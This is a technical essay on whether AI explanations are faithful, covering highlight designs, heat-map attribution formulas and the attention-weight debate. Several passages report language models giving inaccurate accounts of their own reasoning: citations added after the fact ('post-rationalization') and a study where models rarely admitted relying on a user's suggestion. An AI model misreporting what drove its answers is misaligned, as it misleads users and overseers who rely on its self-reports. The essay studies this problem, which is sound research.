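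Other researchers still treat plausibility as a requirement. *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) argues that people can't make sense of an explanation unless it is plausible. The weather forecast based on the god of thunder is a counterexample, because it is easy to understand but most people would find it absurd. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, includes plausibility among its criteria partly because it makes people more likely to accept explanations, but acceptance is only a benefit if the explanation is accurate. *Rubrik's Cube* (2025) acknowledges that rewarding plausibility might encourage deception, but its scoring scheme lets evaluators mark an explanation down for implausible evidence and does not check whether the explanation is true.

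The ethical objection is convincing against training an explanation to look human while the model decides on other grounds, but weaker against training the model itself to decide on grounds that people accept. Subramanian and colleagues did something like this when they trained *find* and *filter* on human-labelled objects. The final version of *count* could not access the visual features, so it had to rely on the boxes that those modules chose, whereas a selector that imitates human highlights can still base its choice on "Iran".

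### Predict-select-verify

Jacovi and Goldberg's alternative aims only for the evidence reading. A *predict-select-verify* model works in three steps:

1. The predictor classifies the full text: *ŷ* = *m*ₚ(*x*).
2. The selector marks some words, *h*.
3. The same predictor classifies the marked words alone. The highlight is valid only if the label is the same: *m*ₚ(*h* ⊙ *x*) = *ŷ*.

This order guarantees that the selector marks the words after the decision and that those words are sufficient to produce the same label. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that the words also support the decision. The order does not guarantee that the highlight contains everything that mattered. Because the predictor decides first and uses the full text, the selector cannot dominate the decision, and the design avoids the loss of accuracy in select-predict.

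Jacovi and Goldberg add that Trojan explanations become impossible, and a code can indeed no longer determine the label. But the check accepts any words for which the predictor outputs the right label, including words that mean nothing to a reader. They compare their design to a 2018 experiment by Feng and colleagues, who removed words from texts step by step and found that models could treat surprisingly few remaining words as evidence for the original label. The single word "nice" in the book holder review could also pass, though Jacovi and Goldberg admit that it would probably not be useful evidence. "Supports the decision" therefore means only that the predictor outputs the same label for the marked words alone.

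### Verified evidence that is not the cause

A highlight can pass verification without showing what drove the decision. Suppose that the predictor for the film review adds up a score for each word and outputs "negative" if the total is below zero. "Interesting" scores +2, "disappointed" −1 and "Iran" −3, and all other words score zero. These invented numbers give the following results:

| Input | Total | Label |
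|---|---|---|
| Full review | −2 | Negative |
| "disappointed" alone | −1 | Negative |
| Full review without "disappointed" | −1 | Negative |
| Full review with "Hawaii" instead of "Iran" | +1 | Positive |

"Disappointed" passes verification because the predictor labels the word negative on its own. Deleting it from the review doesn't change the label, but replacing "Iran" flips it. The selector could have marked "Iran", which would also pass, but nothing in the design makes it prefer that word. A selector trained on human highlights would choose "disappointed", and the user would see the same misleading highlight as with select-predict.

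Jacovi and Goldberg state that the marked text does not cause the decision and need not include all the evidence. The highlight is aligned for a reader who expects only supporting evidence, but many people will probably want to know what made the difference to the decision. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) illustrates social misalignment with a highlight that people think the decision was based on, although the model selected it afterwards. Predict-select-verify fits that description whenever readers expect causes.

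Language models that cite sources have the same problem. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) uses the term "post-rationalization" for citations that a model adds to an answer it would have given anyway. The cited document may well support the answer, so checking the citation against it would reveal nothing wrong.

Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, tested whether models can distinguish information that supports an answer from information the answer depends on. They gave eleven frontier models questions along with a user's suggested answer, and asked the models to state what their answer relied on. Then they removed the suggestion and sampled four new answers. They classed the suggestion as influential if the model had originally given the suggested answer but gave it at most once in the four new samples. They classed it as non-influential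 if at least three of the new answers matched it, or if the model had not followed it in the first place.

Nine of the models credited only 1% to 31% of influential suggestions. GPT-5 mini credited 71% of them, but also 65% of the non-influential ones. Balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on the two kinds of suggestion, was between 0.50 and 0.66, where 0.50 is no better than guessing. Zhou and colleagues then trained four smaller open models on statements corrected by the removal test, which raised their balanced accuracy from 0.49–0.80 to 0.85–0.90. About one in six responses still contained an error, and in most of these the model treated agreement with a suggestion as dependence on it.

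A similar removal test would catch the error in the film review, because the label stays negative when "disappointed" is deleted. Predict-select-verify checks only what happens when the predictor is given the marked words without the rest of the text.

### Running a model on masked text

Verification also assumes that the predictor's output for a few isolated words is meaningful. An ordinary classifier learns from complete texts, so its response to a fragment may be partly accidental. Hase and colleagues give the example of a model trained to classify single words as positive or negative. To measure a word's importance, one replaces it with a special mask symbol and compares the outputs. But the model's sentiment training included no lone mask symbols, so its output for one depends largely on its initial settings, including the random numbers training started from. People expect an explanation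 to reflect what the model learned from data, so Hase and colleagues consider such explanations socially misaligned too.

Their solution is to add, for each training text, a copy with the same label that keeps a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the words. This lowered accuracy on full texts by an average of 0.7 percentage points across six datasets, but improved accuracy on masked texts by up to 22.9 points. Jacovi and Goldberg had taken a similar precaution by using BERT, which was originally trained on partly masked text, and by adding randomly highlighted inputs when they trained it for the task.

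The precaution can make verification much harder to pass. Hase and colleagues searched at random for small sets of words that would preserve a model's confidence in its original label. On SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, the best sets they found for ordinary models gave an average of 1.5 points more confidence than the full text. For models trained on fragments, confidence fell by 15.4 points. The change was small on the other datasets. At least on SNLI, much of the apparent evidence came from the ordinary models' erratic responses to unfamiliar input.

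Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023) extend the method in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*. In half of each training batch, they mask a random share of the words, from none to all. They then run a statistical test on the network's internal values to check whether a masked text differs from the kind of text the model was trained on. The test can detect such a difference but, as they acknowledge, cannot prove that there is none.

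Training on fragments also changes what a verified highlight means. The model learns to guess the label of a whole text from whichever words remain, so its output for "disappointed" indicates the likely label of a review containing that word. This output is well defined, but it does not show what the word contributed when the model read the full review.

### Contrastive highlights

Many highlights can pass verification for the same decision, so the selector needs a way to choose a useful one. Jacovi and Goldberg use the foil, which for a classifier is another label the user had in mind.

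Suppose that the model outputs label *c* and the user expected *ĉ*. The user marks a passage *h* that seems to support *ĉ*, and the predictor classifies this passage alone. If the output is not *ĉ*, the user learns that the model does not treat the passage as evidence for *ĉ*. If the output is *ĉ*, the next step is to find the fewest extra words, *h_Δ*, that change it back to *c*. The result is the *contrastive highlight*:

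*h_c* = argmin |*h* + *h_Δ*|, subject to |*h_Δ*| > 0 and *m*ₚ((*h* + *h_Δ*) ⊙ *x*) = *c*

The vertical bars mean the number of marked words, and "argmin" means the combination with the fewest. Jacovi and Goldberg find it by trying the possible extensions one by one. Their numbered instructions for the manual version contradict their prose by deriving *h_c* when the predictor's output for *h* is *not* the foil. The prose is the better guide, since the predictor outputs the foil for *h* in every example they give.

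One example is a news article with the headline "Siemens Says Cellphone Flaw May Hurt Users and Its Profit". The body reports that a software flaw in the company's newest phones might reduce its earnings. The correct category is Business, but the model labeled it Sci/Tech. Jacovi and Goldberg took Business as the foil and had a program automatically choose *h*, the longest highlight that the predictor would label Business. The program chose the body without the headline. Adding "Siemens", "Cell" or "Users" from the headline changed the label to Sci/Tech.

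A developer can conclude that the model classifies the body correctly and that the headline causes the error. A user disputing the decision learns that the model treats the body as evidence for Business, but a single extra word outweighs it. Both conclusions are more specific than a list of words that "support" Sci/Tech.

If *h* really were the longest possible highlight labelled Business, adding *any* word would change the label by definition, which weakens the example. The three words would then be notable only because they lead to Sci/Tech rather than a third category. Jacovi and Goldberg do call the automatic choice a heuristic and consider the manual version more useful.

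The other weakness is that the result covers adding words to the body, not deleting them from the article. Removing "Siemens" from the headline would leave "Cell" and "Users", and adding either word to the body is enough to change the label. The article might well stay in Sci/Tech, so "Siemens" may not be a cause in the classic sense, which requires that the label would have been different without it.

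Contrastive highlights do better than plain verification on the film review. With the invented scores, a user who expected a positive label could mark "Interesting movie", which the predictor labels positive with a total of +2. Adding "disappointed" lowers the total to +1, which is still positive, but adding "Iran" instead lowers it to −1. The contrastive highlight is therefore "Interesting movie" plus "Iran", and the user learns that the country name made the label negative.

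### Whose expectations

Aligned faithfulness depends on what people expect, but Jacovi and Goldberg drew up their eight claims without asking any readers. Different people may read different claims into the same highlights. Hase and colleagues face the same difficulty, and define "people" as a typical person who has heard that these explanations identify the important features. Jacovi and colleagues note that researchers often classify users only by their familiarity with AI or their expertise in the task, and call for research on other cognitive and social differences. Until someone measures these expectations, a developer who intends highlights to serve as evidence is guessing that users will read them that way.

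Developers, however, probably have more influence over expectations than Jacovi and Goldberg allow. Jacovi and colleagues suggest telling people what the system can and cannot do, as one way to limit misplaced comparisons with humans. A predict-select-verify model could display a note that the marked words produce the same label on their own but that other words may have mattered more. Developers would need to test whether users take the note into account.

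Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues (2022), in *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine*, go further and hold that alignment is not a property of the highlight at all. They divide an explanation into *evidence*, which is any objective information taken from the model, and an *interpretation*, which gives it a meaning. (Their "evidence" is broader than the supporting evidence in the eight claims.) If *e* is the evidence and *g* the interpretation, the explanation of output *ŷ* from model *M* is

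*E* = *g*(*e*, *x*, *ŷ*, *M*)

Evidence has no meaning by itself, so only an interpretation of it can be faithful or aligned. In the film review, the evidence is the marked word "disappointed". A faithful interpretation is "given only this word, the predictor labels it negative", while "the model chose negative because of this word" is unfaithful.

This correction is useful because it locates the error in a specific statement that researchers can test. It also implies that developers should publish the intended interpretation along with the marks. But the model's design still matters. The developer of a select-predict model could not truthfully guarantee any of the six claims that readers are likely to make, at least in the sense readers would give them. The only safe interpretation is that the predictor received these words and no others, which is less than most users want to know.

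### Coherence instead of correctness

In the 2022 paper, Jacovi and his colleagues, again including Goldberg, changed the criterion of success. They call an explanation successful if it gives the user a *coherent* mental model, meaning a picture of how the system works that further observations do not contradict. Correctness is no longer part of the definition. A faithful explanation helps to produce such a model, but they do not consider faithfulness strictly necessary.

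One practical reason is that they doubt an explanation of a complex model can be both completely faithful and readable, and people accept explanations from each other without proof. A user can test an explanation's coherence by looking for contradictions for as long as the stakes justify. They think society or regulators should decide how long that is. A user who finds a contradiction can revise their mental model and test it again, so a contradiction does not mean that the explanation has failed.

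They interpret several existing evaluation methods as partial tests of coherence. In a *simulatability* test, for example, people try to predict a model's outputs. A wrong prediction reveals a contradiction in their mental model but may not show where it lies. Correct predictions are also weak evidence that the explanation is sound, because the test may miss a dominant selector, as Jacovi and Goldberg had warned.

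Under the new criterion, users can benefit from experimenting with the film review. Someone who believes that "disappointed" caused the negative label can replace "Iran" with "Hawaii" in the review. The label changes to positive, which contradicts the belief, so the user can look for a better one. This works without any guarantee about how the model produced the highlight.

It also depends on someone trying the right example. If all the reviews a user checks are about Iran, or none are, the user may keep the belief and the explanation counts as successful. The risk is greatest for rare inputs, which a limited search is likely to miss. A bail system that relied on an unusual surname could pass many checks before a defendant with that name appeared. A guarantee about the causal chain would cover that defendant too, provided it concerned what caused the decision and not just what was sufficient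 to reproduce it.

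## What heat-map methods compute, and why no causal chain follows

Heat-maps offer no guarantee comparable to that of a select-predict highlight, which at least ensures that the predictor received only the marked words. Most heat-map methods take a trained model, alter its input or measure how its output responds to a change, and condense the results into one number per feature. The meaning of that number depends on the formula used to compute it.

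### Five ways to score a feature

Let *x* = (*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) be the input and *f*(*x*) the number the model computes for a label, such as its score for "negative". The *baseline* *x*′ is an input that represents the absence of features, for example a black image or a row of blank words. Each method gives feature *i* a score φᵢ.

The simplest score is the *gradient*:

φᵢ = ∂*f*(*x*)/∂*x*ᵢ

The gradient for feature *i* is the rate at which the output changes when that feature changes by a tiny amount and the other features stay fixed. It needs no baseline or averaging, and a single backward pass through the network yields the scores of all the features. Networks that process text represent each word as a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so the gradient for a word is also a list. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (Bastings and Filippova, 2020) distinguishes two ways of turning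 this list into one score. The length of the gradient, treated as a vector, measures *sensitivity*, or how strongly the output would respond to a change in the word. Multiplying the gradient by the embedding entry by entry and adding up the products gives *gradient × input*, which measures *saliency*, the word's effect on this particular output. The two scores can differ. For example, if *f*(*x*) = 5*x* and *x* = 0, the gradient is 5 but gradient × input is 0.

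A gradient can also be close to zero for a feature that matters a lot. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of these methods, gives the example *f*(*x*) = 1 − *e*^(−5*x*) at *x* = 1. Setting *x* to 0 would lower the output from 0.993 to 0, but the gradient at *x* = 1 is only 0.034 because the curve has flattened.

*Occlusion* avoids this problem by replacing the feature with its baseline value:

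φᵢ = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* with *x*ᵢ replaced by *x*′ᵢ)

Occlusion changes one feature at a time, without averaging, so a text of *n* words takes *n* + 1 runs of the model. Some researchers replace a word's embedding with zeros and others delete the word, and the two approaches may give different scores.

*Integrated gradients* moves all the features together, in a straight line from the baseline to the input:

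φᵢ = (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂*f*(*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′))/∂*x*ᵢ dα

The method computes the gradient for feature *i* at each point on the line, averages these gradients, and multiplies the average by the feature's actual value minus its baseline value. Software approximates the average with 20 to 300 steps along the line. The scores add up to *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′), a property called *completeness*, so the single feature in the flattened curve above gets the full 0.993.

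*LIME*, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, makes many copies of the input with random sets of features removed and runs the model on each. It then fits a simple model to the outputs. Let *z* be a list of ones and zeros showing which features a copy keeps, and *x*(*z*) the copy itself. The simple model is usually linear, *g*(*z*) = φ₀ + Σφᵢ*z*ᵢ, and LIME chooses the φs that minimize

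Σ π(*z*)(*f*(*x*(*z*)) − *g*(*z*))² + Ω(*g*)

The weight π(*z*) is larger for copies that resemble the original, and Ω penalizes complicated explanations. LIME changes many features at once, and each score summarizes the outputs for all the copies. The baseline is whatever replaces the removed features.

*Shapley values* come from game theory, where they divide the winnings of a group among its players. Starting from the baseline, one adds the features one at a time and records how much the output changes when feature *i* arrives. The score is the average change over all possible orders. If *N* is the set of features and *v*(*S*) is the output when only the features in *S* are present, then

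φᵢ = Σ [|*S*|!(*n* − |*S*| − 1)!/*n*!] · [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)]

where the sum runs over every set *S* that leaves out *i*. These scores are also complete. An exact calculation needs *v* for all 2ⁿ sets, which is 8,192 for the 13-word film review, so programs usually estimate the values from a sample. The baseline can be a single input or an average over a dataset.

### One heat-map for two models

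The film-review classifier adds up a score for each word. If each feature is 1 when its word is present and 0 when it is absent, and LIME uses no penalty, all five methods return those scores, such as −3 for "Iran". Their results differ when the effect of one word depends on another.

Consider two other classifiers that check only for "Iran" (*x*₁) and "disappointed" (*x*₂). The AND model labels a review negative if it contains both words, and the OR model if it contains at least one. To compute gradients, one needs formulas that also cover values between 0 and 1:

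AND: *f*(*x*₁, *x*₂) = *x*₁*x*₂

OR: *f*(*x*₁, *x*₂) = *x*₁ + *x*₂ − *x*₁*x*₂

The review contains both words, so the input is (1, 1), and the baseline is (0, 0). Both models output 1 for the input and 0 for the baseline. For "Iran", the calculations are as follows:

- **Gradient:** The formula is *x*₂ for AND and 1 − *x*₂ for OR, which gives 1 and 0.
- **Occlusion:** Removing "Iran" leaves (0, 1). The AND output falls to 0, a difference of 1, while the OR output stays at 1, a difference of 0.
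- **Integrated gradients:** On the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the gradient is α for AND and 1 − α for OR. Both average 0.5.
- **Shapley values:** In the AND model, "Iran" adds 0 if it arrives first and 1 if it arrives second. In the OR model, it adds 1 if it arrives first and 0 if it arrives second. Both average 0.5.

The scores for "disappointed" are the same because the two words have identical roles. The table includes LIME with two weightings of the four possible copies.

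| Method | OR | AND |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (0, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Occlusion | (0, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Integrated gradients | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Shapley values | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| LIME, equal weights | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| LIME, weight halved for each removed word | (0.33, 0.33) | (0.67, 0.67) |

Removing "Iran" would change the decision in the AND model but not in the OR model, yet integrated gradients and Shapley values produce the same heat-map for both. Completeness requires the scores to add up to 1, and each model treats the two words alike. Any complete method that gives interchangeable features equal scores must therefore assign 0.5 to each word in both models.

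Occlusion correctly measures the effect of removing one word, but in the OR model it gives both words a score of zero, even though removing both would change the negative prediction. Philosophers call this overdetermination. It is also a problem for the classic account of causation, which would count neither word as a cause. *An Interventional Approach to Real-Time Disaster Assessment via Causal Attribution* (2025) defines a feature as *necessary* if changing it alone, with the others fixed, changes the prediction. By this definition, both words are necessary in the AND model, while in the OR model neither is necessary but each is sufficient, a difference that a score of 0.5 does not show.

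A heat-map has only one number per feature, which is part of the difficulty. Bastings and Filippova, who favour these methods, concede that a collection of scores for single words is an explanation "only in a very narrow sense". They point to an extension of integrated gradients that also scores pairs of features. Pair scores could distinguish the two models, because AND requires both words, while either word is enough for OR.

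The heat-map also depends on the baseline. Sarpong and Commey change the baseline of their running example, the AND model, from (0, 0) to (1, 0). Integrated gradients then gives (0, 1), because only the second word differs from the baseline. They consider both heat-maps valid answers to different questions. With the new baseline, the OR model gets (0, 0), since "Iran" alone is enough for a negative label.

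### The lack of an agreed foundation

Researchers have tried to settle which scores are right by proposing axioms, properties that every good method should have. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, argue that the usual axioms are too restrictive. They consider three. Scores must be complete, a feature that never affects the output must score zero, and the scores for a sum of two models must be the sum of their scores. They proved that for a smooth model *f*, any method that satisfies all three has the form

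φ(*x*, *f*) = ∇*f*(*x*₀) ⊙ (*x* − *x*′) + remainder

Here ∇*f*(*x*₀) is the list of gradients at any chosen point *x*₀. If features range from 0 to 1 and small changes to the model cause only small changes in the scores, the remainder is at most *LnM*/2, where *L* measures how much the scores change when the model changes and *M* is the model's greatest curvature. A linear model has no curvature, so all such methods reduce to gradient × input when the baseline is zero. This is why they agree on the classifier that adds up word scores. The theorem is much less informative about the AND model, where the bound on the remainder is at least as large as the scores.

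Taimeskhanov and Garreau's alternative starts from very simple models that output 1 inside a box and 0 outside it. One chooses scores for these models, then builds up the scores for any other model by addition. In their introductory version with two features, the score of the first is

φ₁ = ∫₀¹ *f*(*x*₁, *y*) d*y*

This is the average output when the first feature keeps its value and the second takes every value from 0 to 1. For the review containing both words, each word scores 0.5 in the AND model and 1 in the OR model. The scores differ between the models, but they measure how far one word is enough by itself, not what would happen without it. Other starting scores lead to other existing methods, so the framework makes the choice explicit but does not show which one is right. Taimeskhanov and Garreau write that no theoretical foundation has gained wide acceptance and that researchers do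 not agree on what a "correct" explanation is.

Sarpong and Commey go further, arguing that every method makes assumptions and that asking which of two conflicting heat-maps is correct usually amounts to asking which axioms one prefers. This is persuasive when the question is open. But a defendant who asks whether the bail decision would have been different without a certain word has already specified the question, and the scores of 0.5 do not help answer it, whichever axioms they satisfy.

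### Jacovi and Goldberg's argument

Jacovi and Goldberg raise a more basic problem than the choice of formula. A select-predict highlight is part of the model's causal chain, so it is clear what it would mean for the highlight to be faithful. For heat-maps, they argue, researchers had not envisioned a suitable chain in which the model uses the heat-map to reach its decision. If faithfulness means accurate causal attribution, then without such a chain there is no definite causal claim that could be accurate.

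Earlier studies cast doubt on heat-maps of attention weights and saliency scores. Jacovi and Goldberg extend this doubt to all heat-map explanations, including those produced by LIME and by SHAP, a popular software package for Shapley values.

Because heat-maps lack a clear causal chain, their social attribution is also hard to discuss. The paper suggests two partial solutions. One is to apply a cut-off and treat the result as a highlight. The highlighted words then serve as supporting evidence, without being presented as sufficient for the decision. The other is to read the heat-map as a set of comparisons, such as "'Iran' mattered more than 'disappointed'". For both the AND and OR models, the comparison would be that the words mattered equally, which is true but doesn't show what removing a word would do.

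They add that every explanation has a foil, even if nobody states it. LIME compares the original with all its altered copies, many of which are not natural language. For the film review, one copy might read "Interesting about history only that". Someone asking why the review was labelled negative probably has a more ordinary alternative in mind, such as the same review about Hawaii.

The argument relies on the claim that nobody had proposed a suitable causal chain by 2020, which does not prove that none is possible. For example, a model could multiply each word by a score before classifying the text. Attention weights do something similar, although researchers dispute their causal role. The argument also seems too strict if it requires the heat-map to help produce the decision. Jacovi and Goldberg's own predict-select-verify highlights do not help produce it, but they get a definite meaning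 from the verification step. A heat-map could presumably gain a meaning in the same way.

### Three meanings of "causal role"

In one sense, a heat-map has a causal role only if it is a step in the computation. The test is whether altering the heat-map would change the decision. For all five methods it would not, because the software calculates the scores from a model that produces its output without them. Jacovi and Goldberg are right about heat-maps in this sense. They cite Grimsley, Mayfield and Bursten (2020), who hold in *Why Attention is Not Explanation* that causal explanation requires *surgical* interventions, which change one variable without disturbing the others. That paper is about attention layers, so it supports the general standard more directly than the claim about LIME or Shapley values.

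A heat-map can instead report what an intervention on the input would do. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, treat the inputs of a program as causes of its output. They admit that this sounds trivial, but it has consequences for Shapley values, which require a decision about what happens to absent features. Janzing and colleagues compare two averages for the output when only the features in *S* are known:

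Interventional: E[*f*(*x*_S, *X*_rest)]

Conditional: E[*f*(*x*_S, *X*_rest) | *X*_S = *x*_S]

The interventional average sets the chosen features to fixed values and draws the rest from all cases, while the conditional average draws the rest only from cases that already have those values. Janzing and colleagues show that the interventional average equals E[*Y* | do(*X*_S = *x*_S)], where E is the average over the data. This is the standard expression for the expected output *Y* after someone sets those inputs by hand.

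Janzing and colleagues give the example of a model that uses only the first of two columns, *f*(*x*₁, *x*₂) = *x*₁, in data where the columns always match and are equally often 0 and 1. For the input (1, 1), the output exceeds its average by 0.5. Interventional Shapley values assign the whole 0.5 to the first column. Conditional Shapley values assign 0.25 to each, although the model doesn't use the second column. The original justification for SHAP used the conditional average, but the software approximated it with the interventional one, which Janzing and colleagues consider the right choice anyway. Other researchers defend the conditional average because the interventional one runs the model on combinations that never occur, such as a 1 in the first column and a 0 in the second. This is a fair reason not to rely on the model's outputs for such inputs, but the second column still isn't a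 cause of the output.

In the remaining sense, the heat-map describes causes in the world. Suppose a model predicts pneumonia from a patient's recorded symptoms, and the heat-map gives "cough" a high score. Deleting the word from the record may lower the predicted risk, but suppressing the cough would not cure the pneumonia. Janzing and colleagues point out that the predicted outcome may cause the input features, so their analysis distinguishes a feature of the real object from the corresponding value fed into the program.

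These distinctions help to sort out a disagreement about whether heat-maps are causal at all. Sarpong and Commey say that most methods, including all those based on gradients, compute only associations. They list three misreadings that they say have appeared in published applied papers, though they do not name the papers:

- A certain feature caused the prediction.
- Increasing a feature by one unit would change the prediction by the amount of its score.
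- One feature is more important than another for the underlying phenomenon.

According to Sarpong and Commey, no standard method supports any of these statements without strong extra assumptions about how the data arose. They are right about the claim concerning the underlying phenomenon, because it is about causes in the world. The claim about one unit is also unsafe. In the example, integrated gradients and Shapley values both give "Iran" a score of 0.5 in both models, but removing the word changes the output by 1 in the AND model and by 0 in the OR model.

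Sarpong and Commey's verdict is too broad when applied to the claim that a feature caused the prediction. Occlusion supports that claim whenever replacing the feature changes the decision, with no assumptions about where the data came from. In their survey, Sarpong and Commey describe one version of Shapley values as a "hard intervention". Janzing and colleagues state that the only causal knowledge they need is that the program's inputs cause its output, although Sarpong and Commey write that they require a correct causal graph, a diagram of what causes what.

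Gradients also measure the effects of interventions, but only very small ones. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) tested this on features inside language models instead of input words. Gradient-based scores closely matched the measured effects of small changes. When the changes were five times as large, the effect differed from the score by more than half the score's size in most cases. The scores were still useful for choosing which features to remove, because removing the features they selected had larger effects than removing those selected by correlation, for every model and task.

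*Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) reports better agreement for a larger change. On synthetic data, gradient-based scores correlated strongly with the average effect of shifting each input by one standard deviation, especially when the relationships in the data were linear. This is evidence that gradients can track the effects of interventions, but it is weaker evidence about single decisions. Averages can correlate strongly even when errors on particular inputs are large, and deleting a word from a text is not a small change with a nearly linear effect.

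Even a correct report of an intervention's effect does not show the steps inside the model. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) distinguishes a part's *causal relevance* (whether changing it affects behaviour) from its *causal role* (what it does). Temporarily silencing a certain brain region in zebra finches disrupts their singing at once, but birds with permanent damage to the same region recover their song. The temporary effect came from disturbing other circuits, so it did not show what the region itself contributes. Neural networks can likewise compensate when researchers disable a component. Occluding input words also has this limitation, since it shows that the AND model needs "Iran" but not how the model combines it with "disappointed".

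### The barometer objection

One could object that Jacovi and Goldberg misunderstand what measurements are for when they demand a causal chain. A sailor can learn from a falling barometer that a storm is coming, even though the barometer does not cause the storm and holding its needle still would not prevent it. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) states the general principle that intervening on an effect does not change its cause. Similarly, a heat-map could provide accurate information about a decision without having played any part in it.

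The objection has some support in the literature. Grimsley and colleagues argue that non-causal explanations remain possible where surgical interventions fail. They describe one philosophical theory in which an explanation answers a why-question and is judged by its relevance to that question. Bastings and Filippova recommend gradient and occlusion methods to developers because the scores typically reflect the whole path from the input words to the output. Neither argument depends on the model using the heat-map.

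The objection shows that a heat-map need not be a step in the decision. But a barometer measures a known quantity, air pressure, and anyone can check the reading against another instrument. A heat-map needs to measure an equally definite quantity. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make this demand of research on the internal parts of language models, and it applies equally well to inputs. They ask researchers to state the *estimand* (the exact quantity that would answer the question) and the *intervention class* (the changes that would reveal it). They also separate claims about association (two things occur together) from claims about interventions and counterfactuals. Evidence for one kind of claim does not automatically support the next.

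Occlusion can meet the demand with a sentence such as "replacing this word with a blank, and leaving the rest alone, lowers the score for 'negative' by 0.6". The gradient can meet it for a tiny change. The other methods report averages over many interventions, which are harder to state and rarely match what a reader would try. Shapley values average over every order of adding words. For text, integrated gradients passes through mixtures of a blank's embedding and a word's embedding that do not correspond to any word. LIME's scores depend on which copies it samples and how it weights them, as the 0.33 and 0.67 in the example show.

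Sarpong and Commey observe that users rarely see the mathematical choices behind a heat-map, and they propose that researchers report ten items, including the baseline and the treatment of absent features. Readers also need to know which system the scores describe. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026), the SHAP scores explain a probe, a separate model that makes predictions from a language model's internal features. The study calls these scores correlational and tests the causal claim separately, by removing or strengthening the features and measuring how the language model's behaviour changes.

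Full reporting would make clear what each heat-map means, but the heat-map might still not answer the reader's question. Joshi and colleagues call hypotheses that the available evidence cannot tell apart an *equivalence class*. With a baseline of (0, 0), the AND and OR models belong to the same class for a reader who has only the integrated gradients or Shapley values for this review. That reader could know exactly how the software calculated 0.5 and still not know whether the label depends on "Iran". Deleting the word and running the model again would show whether it does.

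## Attention weights: a real step in the computation with a disputed causal role

Attention weights are an exception among heat-maps because the model uses them to produce its output. Many neural networks compute a weight for each word and combine the words according to those weights. Researchers had often displayed the weights as explanations, and three papers in 2019 disputed whether this was justified.

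### How attention weights work

In the text classifiers at the centre of the dispute, an *encoder* first turns each word into a list of numbers called a *hidden state*, *h*ₜ. The usual encoder was a BiLSTM, a network that reads the text in both directions, so each hidden state can contain information from every word. The attention layer gives each hidden state a weight αₜ. No weight is negative, and together they add up to 1. The model then computes the output *ŷ* from the weighted sum:

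*h*_α = Σ αₜ*h*ₜ

*ŷ* = σ(θ · *h*_α)

Here θ is a list of learned numbers and σ converts the result into a probability. If "disappointed" has a weight of 0.6, its hidden state makes up 60% of the mixture, so changing the weights can change the output. But the weight applies to the hidden state at that word's position, and what this implies about the word itself is a separate question.

### Different weights, same output

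Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions. They tested both expectations on text classification, question answering and judging whether one sentence follows from another.

Jain and Wallace measured the agreement between attention weights and gradients with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. With a BiLSTM, the average τ was 0.37 on film reviews and about 0.1 on posts about hockey and baseball. With a simpler encoder that processes each word separately, it was about 0.65 on both. Gradients have faults of their own, and Jain and Wallace did not treat them as the correct answer. The difference between the encoders is more informative, because it suggests that attention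 weights and gradients diverge when the encoder combines information from different words.

To test the second expectation, they shuffled each text's weights 100 times without changing the hidden states. They also searched for "adversarial" weights, which differ as much as possible from the originals but change a classifier's output by no more than 0.01. One film review contained the phrase "what a waste of time". The original weights emphasized "waste" and the adversarial weights emphasized "was", but both produced an output of 0.01, which is strongly negative. Shuffling this review's weights typically changed the output by only 0.006.

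However, when the model identified a patient as diabetic from hospital records, shuffling the weights often changed the prediction a lot. Jain and Wallace suspected that a few words in these records were very strong signs of diabetes.

### Setting weights to zero

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, removed weights instead of rearranging them. They set one or more weights to zero, rescaled the others to add up to 1, and reran only the final classification step. Their models classified texts by topic or rating, with five or ten classes.

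Some of these models applied attention to whole sentences, usually ten or fewer per text. In 84% to 90% of texts across datasets, the decision stayed the same whether the researchers removed the highest-weighted sentence or a random one. In another 8% to 12%, the decision changed only when they removed the highest-weighted sentence, so the weights were somewhat informative.

An unchanged decision is weak evidence that a sentence was unimportant. Serrano and Smith point out that a question about sport may contain several sentences that each reveal the topic. The two words in the OR model are redundant in the same way.

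Their other test partly avoids this problem by removing items one after another until the decision changes. They compared removing items in order of attention weight with removing them in order of gradient, here the rate at which the decision score changes with each weight. In every model with an encoder, the gradient order changed the decision sooner in at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention order did. The items with the highest attention weights were therefore often not the smallest set that the decision depended on, even though the test considered only the hidden states and not the original words.

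### Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the layer that computes them. Jain and Wallace had invented the adversarial weights separately for each text, and nobody had shown that a trained model would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also regard attention as "an explanation; not the explanation". The model reduces the 179 words of an average film review in the data to a single number, so it is unsurprising that many combinations of weights give the same result.

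They first replaced the learned weights with equal ones. This lowered the F1 score (a measure of classification accuracy from 0 to 1) by less than 0.01 on two news datasets. They concluded that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it" and dropped both datasets. They also retrained the original model from eight random starting points to see how much the weights vary without an adversary. The weights varied little on SST, a set of sentences from film reviews, but widely for patients without diabetes.

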